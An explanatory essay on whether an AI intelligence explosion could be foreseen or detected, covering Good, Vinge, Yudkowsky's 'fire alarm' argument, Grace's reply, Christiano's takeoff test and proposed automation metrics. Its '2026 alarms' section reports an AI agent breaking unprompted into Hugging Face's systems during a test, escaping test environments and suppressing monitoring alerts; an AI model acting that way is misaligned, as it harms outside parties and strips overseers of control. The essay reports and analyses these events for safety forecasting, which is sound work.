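# Whether an AI intelligence explosion could be recognised in advance, and what it would mean to be the generation that triggers it

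## What an intelligence explosion is, and what recognising one would involve

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, and for decades it was discussed mostly in science fiction and by a few mathematicians. By 2026 AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their own research their systems did, and economists were working out under what conditions such a process would sustain itself. There is now some urgency in asking whether people could know that an intelligence explosion was coming or had begun, and whether they could know that theirs was the one generation in history to trigger it.

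### Turing, Good and Vinge

The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early version of the idea on BBC radio in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for The '51 Society, a discussion programme made in Manchester. He disputed the common claim that nobody can make a machine think for them. Towards the end, he supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and considered the consequences. He expected them to overtake human abilities before long, since they would not die and could improve by talking to one another, and he thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He did not describe one machine making the next.

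The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, supplied that in a lecture for IBM. Once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing a better one, and at that point, he said, an "explosion" will clearly occur. The fuller argument came a few years later from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes up one paragraph and runs like this:

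1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

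The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow nearly entirely from the definition. The argument could fail at the fourth. A machine that designs a slightly better machine does not guarantee a runaway, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the series might stop. Good gave no reason to rule this out, and economists now study the question with data, using an equation for the strength of the feedback. The 1965 version also starts from a very high level, a machine better than everyone at everything. The 1959 lecture required only a machine good enough at designing machines, which is much closer to what researchers discuss today.

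In 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion altogether. He argued that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, then for perhaps twice the money they could build one that surpassed people. Good himself thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. None did, but he also expected such a machine to use a very large artificial neural network and to have high linguistic ability, which is a fair description of the leading AI systems of 2026.

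In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) also argued that the future beyond an intelligence explosion would be hard to foresee. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines doing the same at far higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals. He called the arrival of such machines the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had felt its effect first, because they extrapolate for a living and had begun to run into "an opaque wall across the future".

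Vinge thought that people could see an intelligence explosion approaching, but could not foresee the world after it. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed warning signs, such as machines taking over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas becoming commonplace in months rather than decades. He also named a sign that it was not coming, which was computer hardware ceasing to improve in the early 2000s. But he doubted that people would recognise the moment it began, which he thought would probably come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", who might believe they were only adjusting some settings. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Someone might accept that the approach would be visible and still reject the claim that the world after it cannot be foreseen.

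### How AI research could feed on itself

The current version of the idea starts from automating AI research, which means using AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows that some prominent AI researchers take the idea seriously.

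They describe a loop in which AI systems get better and faster at research, and so amount to a larger research workforce. That workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if running an expert-level AI researcher takes about as much computing power as running a current system, a single leading company already has enough for the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

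Tools have long helped to make better tools. Engineers design new computer chips with software that runs on existing ones, and nobody calls that an explosion. If an intelligence explosion is different, it is because the technology takes over more of the work, so each advance speeds up a larger part of the process. By one crude measure, AI's share of the work is already high. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People still made most of the decisions about which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

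AI can improve AI through software, which includes algorithms, training data, code and working methods, or through hardware, meaning chips. The research organisation Forethought divides the hardware route into designing better chips and manufacturing more of them. The routes differ most in how long one cycle of improvement takes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that smaller improvements to an existing model take much less time. Getting a new chip design into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years, so the software cycle could repeat several times before a new chip factory was finished.

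A software-driven intelligence explosion is one that comes from software alone, with the stock of hardware roughly constant. Forethought considers it the kind that could happen most suddenly. If the software loop turned out too weak to accelerate by itself, the chip loops might still produce an explosion that began at about the pace of 2020–2024 and then sped up. That would be easier to notice, because a construction boom in chip factories is hard to hide, whereas a software explosion could begin inside existing data centres, among systems that a company uses internally and has not released.

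Writers also use the term "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. A takeoff could happen without an intelligence explosion if AI improved steadily over several decades. Progress could also accelerate sharply but level off well before AI far exceeded human ability, which would be an explosion without a complete takeoff.

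### What people might mean by recognising one

Recognising an intelligence explosion might mean forecasting years ahead that it will come and roughly when. It might mean detecting its onset, at or near the moment when AI-driven acceleration begins to sustain itself. Or it might mean knowing that this change is the decisive transition of history, after which the main course of events is settled.

A person can forecast an intelligence explosion correctly but fail to notice when it begins, or notice it but misjudge its importance. Suppose an economist writes in 2015 that AI will begin to drive its own progress around 2030. The acceleration begins in 2029, inside one company, and she misses it because the company keeps releasing public products at its usual pace. Her brother, an engineer there who has always dismissed her forecast, notices that each round of improvement takes less time than the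 one before. Within weeks he realises what is happening and tells the family that humanity's future is now decided. He is wrong, because progress levels off two years later and a war in the 2070s does far more to shape that future.

Forecasting an intelligence explosion, detecting one and knowing that it is decisive require different evidence. A forecast relies on long-term trends and a theory of how they will continue. Detection requires current measurements, and Chan and colleagues point out that much of this data exists only inside the companies that are automating their research. To know that a transition is decisive, someone would have to compare it with every other period, including future ones, and measurements of how fast AI is improving cannot provide that comparison.

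The philosopher Derek Parfit used the phrase "hinge of history" for a period that decides how the rest of human history goes. An intelligence explosion could be such a period, but someone could be sure that an explosion was under way and still doubt that it would decide the rest of history.

### The missing test

An intelligence explosion would be easier to detect if people agreed on what it was. The disagreement begins with recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might pass from human level to superintelligence, uses "self" to mean only that the process refers back to itself, so an AI system that builds an entirely new system counts.

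People disagree about how strong the feedback has to be for the term to apply. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some writers, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback at all. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that needs no human help. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even to cases where humans do nearly all the work and the gains soon taper off. Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously.

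*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, largely avoids the term because of the confusion. It focuses instead on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing.

| What has to be true | Who works with it | Had it happened by autumn 2026? |
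|---|---|---|
| AI contributes in some way to improving AI | Karpathy, Musk, Ord | Yes, long before |
| Feedback makes growth faster than exponential | Some writers in METR's survey | Depends on the measure of progress |
| AI alone can keep progress accelerating | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Not yet, though probably getting close, on Chan and colleagues' reading |
| AI builds its successor without human help | Anthropic | No, as of Anthropic's June account |

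So two people could agree on every fact about an AI company and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement had begun there.

"Intelligence explosion" is no better defined. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect the data needed to detect the onset of one, but they concede in a note to that recommendation that making the concept precise is tricky and "remains an area for future work". They lack an operational definition, which would specify what to measure and what reading would count as an intelligence explosion. "Years of advances into months" leaves open how many years or months, what the advances are in, and how long the pace must last.

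Self-sustaining acceleration is the most promising marker of the onset. Chan and colleagues treat it as necessary for a software-driven explosion. It is not obviously sufficient, since an acceleration could sustain itself and still be too gentle to compress years of progress into months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly places the onset at a boundary of stability, tracked by a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow or die out. On this view, no test that an AI system could pass would mark the onset, because the onset does not depend on AI reaching a particular level of intelligence. An observer would need to know how much a gain in AI's research ability speeds up the next gain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes that existing evaluations measure parts of this feedback loop but do not yet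 identify that effect.

Even whether progress is accelerating can be unclear, because researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence. Ord uses chess to show how much the choice of scale matters. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. He also argues that measurements over a limited stretch can be evidence for or against an explosion, but can neither confirm nor rule one out without strong assumptions about how the curve continues.

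Ord also considers a case where the definitions disagree. Suppose AI made research ten times faster and then held it at that speed. A decade of progress would arrive every year, which sounds very much like an explosion as Chan and colleagues describe it. But once research had settled at the new speed, an observer looking for a continually rising growth rate would not find one.

How an intelligence explosion is defined matters because people intend to act on the answer. The same events could make a forecast of an explosion by 2030 true on one definition and false on another. Disagreement over the definition is a bigger problem for detection. Chan and colleagues warn that the window for action may close once an explosion begins, which would leave little time to argue over what counts. They suggest tracking the share of research contributions that come from AI systems and the rate at which algorithms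 become more efficient. Both measures are sensible, but Chan and colleagues don't specify what level of either should lead an observer to conclude that an explosion has begun.

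## The view that no agreed warning will come

Even if researchers agreed on what rate of progress counts as an intelligence explosion, people would still have to agree that the evidence had reached it, and be willing to act on that publicly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that this would not happen in time. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Such AI could take over AI research, so if AGI came without an agreed warning, an intelligence explosion that followed from it would also come without one. An explosion might even begin earlier, with AI that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at much else, and the signs would then be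 even harder to read.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm mainly creates common knowledge, although most people would say its purpose is to let them know about a fire. When it rings, everyone knows that it is time to leave, and everyone knows that everyone else knows it, so nobody looks foolish by standing up. He reasoned that alarms go off so often when nothing is burning that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, yet people who would hesitate over the smoke will walk out when they hear the alarm.

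His evidence was an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley (1968) described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They asked students to fill out a questionnaire, then piped smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, but only 10% did when sitting with two actors told to stay calm. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. If each participant had been as likely to report the smoke as a lone student, independently of the others, at least one person would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in only three of the eight, even though the smoke became thick enough to make them cough.

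Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to appear calm while watching the others, and everyone takes everyone else's calm as a sign of safety. He thought people were behaving this way about AI. They would say they were too unsure about when AGI would arrive to do anything yet, but he suspected they were really worried about looking silly. He proposed a test for anyone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years and feels that this is too uncertain to act on. That person should imagine that everyone else on Earth gives it the same chance and agrees on what to do. If acting now then feels much easier, the hesitation was not caused by uncertainty about the date.

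The experiment is good evidence that people react more slowly when those around them stay calm, but much weaker evidence about why. Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, a reply to Yudkowsky, pointed to an earlier study in which Latané and Darley had participants listen to what sounded like someone having a seizure in another room. Participants who thought that four other people could hear it were much less likely to help, even though the others could not see what they did, so embarrassment does not explain the result very well. The students who ignored the smoke also said afterwards that they had decided it was not a fire, and two of them thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Grace added that there was no fire, so the groups that sat still were correct, and it isn't obvious that the lone students reasoned well. The cause may not matter much for Yudkowsky's argument.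 If people take their cue from calm neighbours for any reason, they will react less to ambiguous evidence about AI in a group than they would alone.

### Why no achievement would count

People who want to put off preparing for AGI usually assume that some event will show everyone when to start. Yudkowsky asked what that event could be. An impressive achievement by AI would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows beforehand how much intelligence a task requires. The first hard-looking tasks that AI masters will therefore tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, researchers learned a little about the progress of AI, and also that a machine can play superb chess without being good at anything else. Yudkowsky took the success of DeepMind's AlphaGo at the board game Go more seriously, because its methods were more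 general. But he accepted that a sceptic could say Go had turned out to be easy too, and that nobody could prove otherwise without watching a thousand Earths develop AI and counting how often AGI followed.

The record since then mostly supports him. The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as milestones once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has passed them all without any general agreement that AGI was close. Some people thought the release of ChatGPT came closest to an alarm, because public awareness rose and AI safety work increased a lot afterwards.

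Yudkowsky also did not trust experts' sense of difficulty as a guide to how far away AGI is. He argued that researchers at the frontier always work on whatever is barely possible with current tools, so their work will feel like a struggle whether AGI is fifty years away or two. Prominent researchers who thought AGI was distant tended to say that they did not know how to build it, that they struggled to get current systems to work, and that those systems were still stupid. By the time they can see how to build AGI, there may be very little time left.

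Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One said AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. A few months later scores jumped suddenly, though not as far as 80%. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel had no model of progress behind its confidence.

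A survey of 352 AI researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2017 offers limited support for this view. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, researchers gave it a 50% chance within 44 years. Others, asked when every occupation could be automated, gave 121 years, although the two questions sound almost identical. The questionnaire may explain some of the gap, because the second group had first answered questions about individual jobs. Even so, a forecast that shifts by decades depending on how the question is asked is too unreliable to wait for.

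A rational forecast can also stay the same until the event happens. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 expects to need twenty more rolls, and she still expects that just before she rolls the 1. If AGI depended on discoveries that were as unpredictable as those rolls, even perfectly rational people with no fear of embarrassment would get no warning. This seems to me the part of Yudkowsky's case that depends least on psychology, though it works only if progress towards AGI, like past rolls of a die, gives no sign of how close the end is.

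Yudkowsky therefore predicted "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI". He thought many striking papers might persuade some sceptics to cut their estimates to fifteen or ten years, but others would keep pointing to things AI still could not do, such as writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and the argument is now about other abilities.

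### The last step may look ordinary and happen in private

A fast takeoff would make the problem worse. Suppose an AI researcher's job takes three abilities: writing code, running experiments and choosing which questions to ask. AI reaches human level at writing code first and keeps improving while its developers work on the rest. By the time it chooses questions as well as a person does, it is far better than any person at code and experiments. That last advance lets the system do the whole job, but a test of how well it chooses questions would show only ordinary human performance.

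The feedback loop could also cross its threshold unnoticed. In a simple version of the reproduction number from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, each gain in AI's research ability leads to a further gain R times as large. An initial gain of one unit eventually adds up to about 3.3 units if R is 0.7 and 10 if R is 0.9, but the total has no limit if R is 1.1. The steps from 0.7 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 1.1 are the same size, and engineers who took both might notice no difference at the time. They would have seen progress speed up before the threshold, but nothing would have shown them when it began to sustain itself.

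Yudkowsky also argued that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in a field know, while everyone else judges by more ordinary knowledge. Even Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi misjudged how near their own breakthroughs were. Yudkowsky thought there was a significant probability that people outside a secret project would see little sign of AGI until it was finished, just as most of the world learned of the atomic bomb from the news about Hiroshima.

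AI companies are less secretive than the Manhattan Project was, but they use their strongest models internally first and withhold much of the data that would show how fast they are progressing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside and outside them are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If companies keep dangerous models internal, the public will know least about the models that should worry it most. So far, though, some information has got out. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Outsiders therefore knew that something much stronger existed,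 even if they could not measure it.

### Grace's reply

Grace agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but thought he was wrong about how people escape from danger, including fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke-room experiment that added a ringing alarm, participants who sat with calm actors still stayed in their seats. In another filmed test, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, and left quickly once a person in a vest told them to go. Grace guessed that alarms mostly help by waking people or alerting those who have not noticed the fire. When alarms do empty a building, it is often because a school or an employer has already decided that everyone must leave.

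She thought that groups normally respond to danger gradually. One person asks casually whether anyone can smell something, another says yes, and a third gets up to look. Each person who shows concern makes it a little less embarrassing for the next. Her examples include two responses that did not need a moment when everybody agreed. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few scientists, followed by a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences and then national bans on the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also began with a few people and led to a conference at Asilomar in California, although some scientists opposed them to the end.

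Grace also noticed that people often show their fear openly. In a large enough crowd, those who have left the building and those still inside may form rival camps, each enjoying its own company and looking down on the other. She thought something like this had happened with climate change. Such a split makes concern easier to express, because a worried person has allies, but universal agreement less likely.

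Yudkowsky thought people should act now, because the uncertainty would feel the same however close AGI was. Grace replied that someone who flees at the first smell of smoke because they expect no alarm cannot tell a dire situation from a mild one. She recommended following the evidence and correcting for the tendency to be reassured by other people's calm.

Grace argues persuasively that societies can act without an alarm, but her examples unfolded over years. Gradual concern only helps if it grows faster than the danger, and an intelligence explosion might compress the dangerous period into months. She was not confident about this either, writing that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" and, in a footnote, that she suspected people would coordinate to act on AI too late.

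Her most useful point is that people build fire alarms and decide in advance what everyone should do when one rings. For AI, that would mean choosing measurable benchmarks before anyone has a stake in the result, getting authoritative agreement on the precautions each would trigger, and perhaps giving someone inside each company the power to halt a project. Yudkowsky doubted that any two people would propose the same alarm. Chan and colleagues' measures have no trigger level, so they are not yet an alarm of this kind.

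### The alarms of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". During a test, its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling it to. In early reactions quoted in Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "quite mind-blowing", and an executive at another technology company called it "extremely scary". By late August OpenAI was also calling it a "warning shot", according to Muncaster's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (2026).

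Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that weeks before the breakout, the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. This resembles the smoke-filled room experiment, although overwork or poor procedures, rather than embarrassment, could explain the company's inaction.

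California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about it, and that this makes it a "public nuisance" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

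OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. It also said the suit had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That may be a fair legal defence, but it is more alarming than the accusation because it suggests the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Boone also notes Bonta's point that, by OpenAI's own account, agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Anyone building Grace's kind of alarm would have to make sure that the AI could not switch it off.

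Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the surge of public attention to AI risk that month. Digital Market Reports noted that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken". Grace's account depends on people like these, who are the first to react to a danger. But most of their colleagues stayed, and an outsider who was unsure about the danger could have found that reassuring.

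The November report by Mills suggests that employees who stayed were also worried. Many at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others thought the companies should stop training new models. OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. The celebrity news site TMZ ran the story the same day, as *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026).

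None of this was a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. The break-in was common knowledge within days, but people disagreed about what it meant. Bonta treated it as corporate negligence, OpenAI as a problem shared by the whole industry, and some employees as a reason to stop. It was also not clearly a sign of an intelligence explosion, since a person can believe that AI agents are dangerous and badly supervised without believing that AI research is about to accelerate by itself.

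Yudkowsky's account of the psychology looks less accurate. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to mock fears of catastrophe right up to the end. But Mills quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praising a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead warning that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". By autumn 2026 fear had become respectable, at least in the companies where it mattered most, yet those companies still did not agree to stop. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. If they are right, a signal that only removed the embarrassment of showing fear would not be enough, because embarrassment is no longer the main thing stopping people from acting.

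The prediction is also hard to refute, since its defenders can dismiss any event that doesn't produce universal agreement as only more smoke. A fairer test is whether anyone had agreed in advance to treat such an event as an alarm. The leading companies had not. If they had agreed in 2025 to halt training for six months after any unprompted attack by one of their systems on an outside company, the announcement of 21 July would have been an alarm, whatever people thought the break-in meant.

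## The view that visible acceleration would come first

Yudkowsky thought the world might look fairly normal until very late. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), expected it to look very strange well before then. If he is right, people would see a lot of evidence before an intelligence explosion became extreme, even if they had not agreed on what would count as an alarm.

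Paul Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) starts from the fact that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. Before anyone makes an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will probably make one that is a bit less good. That system would still be enormously useful, so companies and governments would put it to work, and the world would already be changing fast when the better one arrived. He expected the gap to be years, rather than months or decades. He called this a slow takeoff, but the name is slightly misleading, because he expected AI to have larger effects before superintelligence than believers in a fast takeoff did.

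He thought history mostly supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Yudkowsky accepted that there is always a slightly worse version but denied that its effect must be nearly as large. An hour before physicists achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one, but it was of little use as a source of power.

They also disagreed about chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but who have had very little effect on the world. Christiano considered this the best argument for a sudden jump. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers will try to make even early AI as useful as possible. Yudkowsky replied that humans still show that a small change in design can produce a huge change in ability, whatever evolution was selecting for.

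Evidence since 2018 has supported Christiano's view that weaker AI would be useful. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code when people still made most of the research decisions. But we can't infer from this how fast AI would improve once its progress sustained itself, just as we can't infer from a nearly critical nuclear pile how violent a self-sustaining reaction would be.

### A test using world output

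Christiano also gave a test. He predicted a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, he expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If output doubles in T years, steady annual growth is 2^(1/T) − 1, which gives these rates:

| Time for world output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
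| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Even a "slow" takeoff, in which output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, would therefore involve growth nearly seven times as fast as today's. Christiano would be right if growth rose from 10% to 15%, 25% and 35% over four years, doubling output, and then reached 100% in the fifth, but not if it stayed at 3% until the year it reached 100%.

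For the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo checked a version of the test with longer time periods against the history of world output. One near failure came after 1300, when output doubled in 300 years without having doubled in the previous 1,200. It doesn't quite count as a failure, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was probably recovery.

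World output is a late signal if the acceleration starts inside AI companies. A system that a company uses only for its own research adds little to output until the company sells the results and other businesses adopt them. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. Yet they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. At that rate output would take 14 to 18 years to double, so anyone relying on Christiano's test would see neither of its doublings and would not learn of the explosion.

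AI itself can also change gradually without much effect on total output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. The AI part could grow quickly for years while still too small to affect the total. A commenter on the post calculated when this would happen. Suppose AI can do any job a person can, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within one year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so the total roughly doubled over those four years too, and ordinary human growth would push it past double, meeting Christiano's test. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output, with no four-year doubling beforehand.

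Some people therefore want a different measure. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* calls world output overrated for this purpose. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra proposes asking how much progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. This measure avoids arguments about what counts as superintelligence, and it would probably rise before output did. But it would still lag behind any acceleration in software, since engineers have to build and test physical things.

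### Earlier signals inside the companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and of the consequences. Alan Chan also led the later paper that called for governments to collect such data. He and his co-authors concede that many of the 14 measures lag, because they record automation that has already happened. By the time they look worrying, there may be much less time to act.

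The length of tasks that AI can complete is the best leading indicator. Researchers find out how long tasks take skilled people, then work out the task length at which an AI system succeeds, for example, half the time. On research-like tasks, this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Task length is a leading indicator because AI must be able to do a job before a company can hand it over. But real research has vaguer goals and messier feedback than a benchmark, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues think that benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is.

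A growing gap between internal and released models could also be an early sign. If a company finds that a model is worth more as a researcher than as a product, it has a reason to keep the model to itself, perhaps before the research has produced much. But outsiders would notice the gap late, and it would delay every signal they get from public models. If a company releases its models six months after it starts using them, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, its internal model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its public one can. If the doubling time falls to two months, the internal model can handle tasks eight times as long. A company might also hold a model back because it is dangerous, so observers would need a second measure, such as how much computing power goes to internal AI work and how much to customers.

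How researchers spend their time changes as their work is automated, so it lags behind what AI can do, but it could still change before progress speeds up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking it with software that categorises researchers' on-screen activity. A large shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI and checking its work would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem on a walk, and it would raise privacy concerns.

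The share of research spending that goes to computing lags more. As AI takes over work from people, companies should spend a larger share on computers and a smaller share on salaries, but computing's share can rise for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $4 billion on other research costs. If computing becomes 50% more expensive and nothing else changes, computing's share rises from 60% to 69%, although AI is doing no more of the work. Larger training runs or waste would have a similar effect.

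Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computing power is needed each year to reach the same performance. It lags behind automation because the discoveries have to come first, but of these measures it comes closest to tracking the pace of progress, which is what matters. However, the cause of a gain is hard to identify. One study compared transformers, the design behind most current AI, with an older kind of network. The transformers were 6.3 times as efficient at one amount of computing power and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that amount. A company that only bought more chips could therefore appear to have found better algorithms.

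Even accurate measurements of automation might not predict acceleration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that companies need more automation just to maintain the current pace, as new ideas become harder to find. Missing an acceleration is more dangerous than predicting one that doesn't come. Automating the last job that still needed people, such as choosing the direction of research, might greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measures. Layoffs of researchers might not provide a warning either, since people could become more valuable, and companies could hire more of them, right up until AI can do the whole job.

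At least three companies have set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy sets one at compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. OpenAI has a "High" threshold for models that help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Anthropic's threshold comes closest to defining acceleration, but a company would need months of data to be sure it had crossed it. Companies might also understate their automation for fear of government intervention, so outside auditors would need to check the figures.

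### What people said would change their minds

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a post from January 2026, lists such evidence in advance and grades its strength. The main question is whether extra research labour produces compounding gains. Faster progress alone cannot answer this, because AI companies have been adding labour and computing power at the same time. Continued acceleration after the supply of chips neared its limits would therefore be strong evidence, as would a good randomised trial. A company keeping up with better-equipped rivals through talent would be medium-strength evidence. Large gains from AI coding would be weaker evidence, because choosing good experiments is likely to be the main constraint once AI does the coding.

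The author also wanted to know whether research needs large experiments. If academics with a few chips kept making major contributions, or if methods developed in small experiments kept working in large ones, that would be strong evidence that a shortage of computing power would not hold up millions of AI researchers. Evidence about whether ideas would run out was bound to be weak, because we can infer little from the current rate of discovery about ideas that nobody has looked for.

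A commenter objected that even the strong evidence might be uninformative. A software explosion might depend on a mental ability that AI can scale up but people cannot, such as learning from far fewer experiments. Measuring human research would then be like predicting the spread of COVID-19 from data collected before the virus existed. And if one generation of AI failed to start an explosion, the next might still start one. The author accepted this for the later stages, but expected early AI researchers to work much like a large human workforce, so poor returns now would make an explosion less likely to start.

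That seems a reasonable defence of looking, but the timetable is a problem. The author expected reasonably decisive evidence by 2030, but in their September paper, Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

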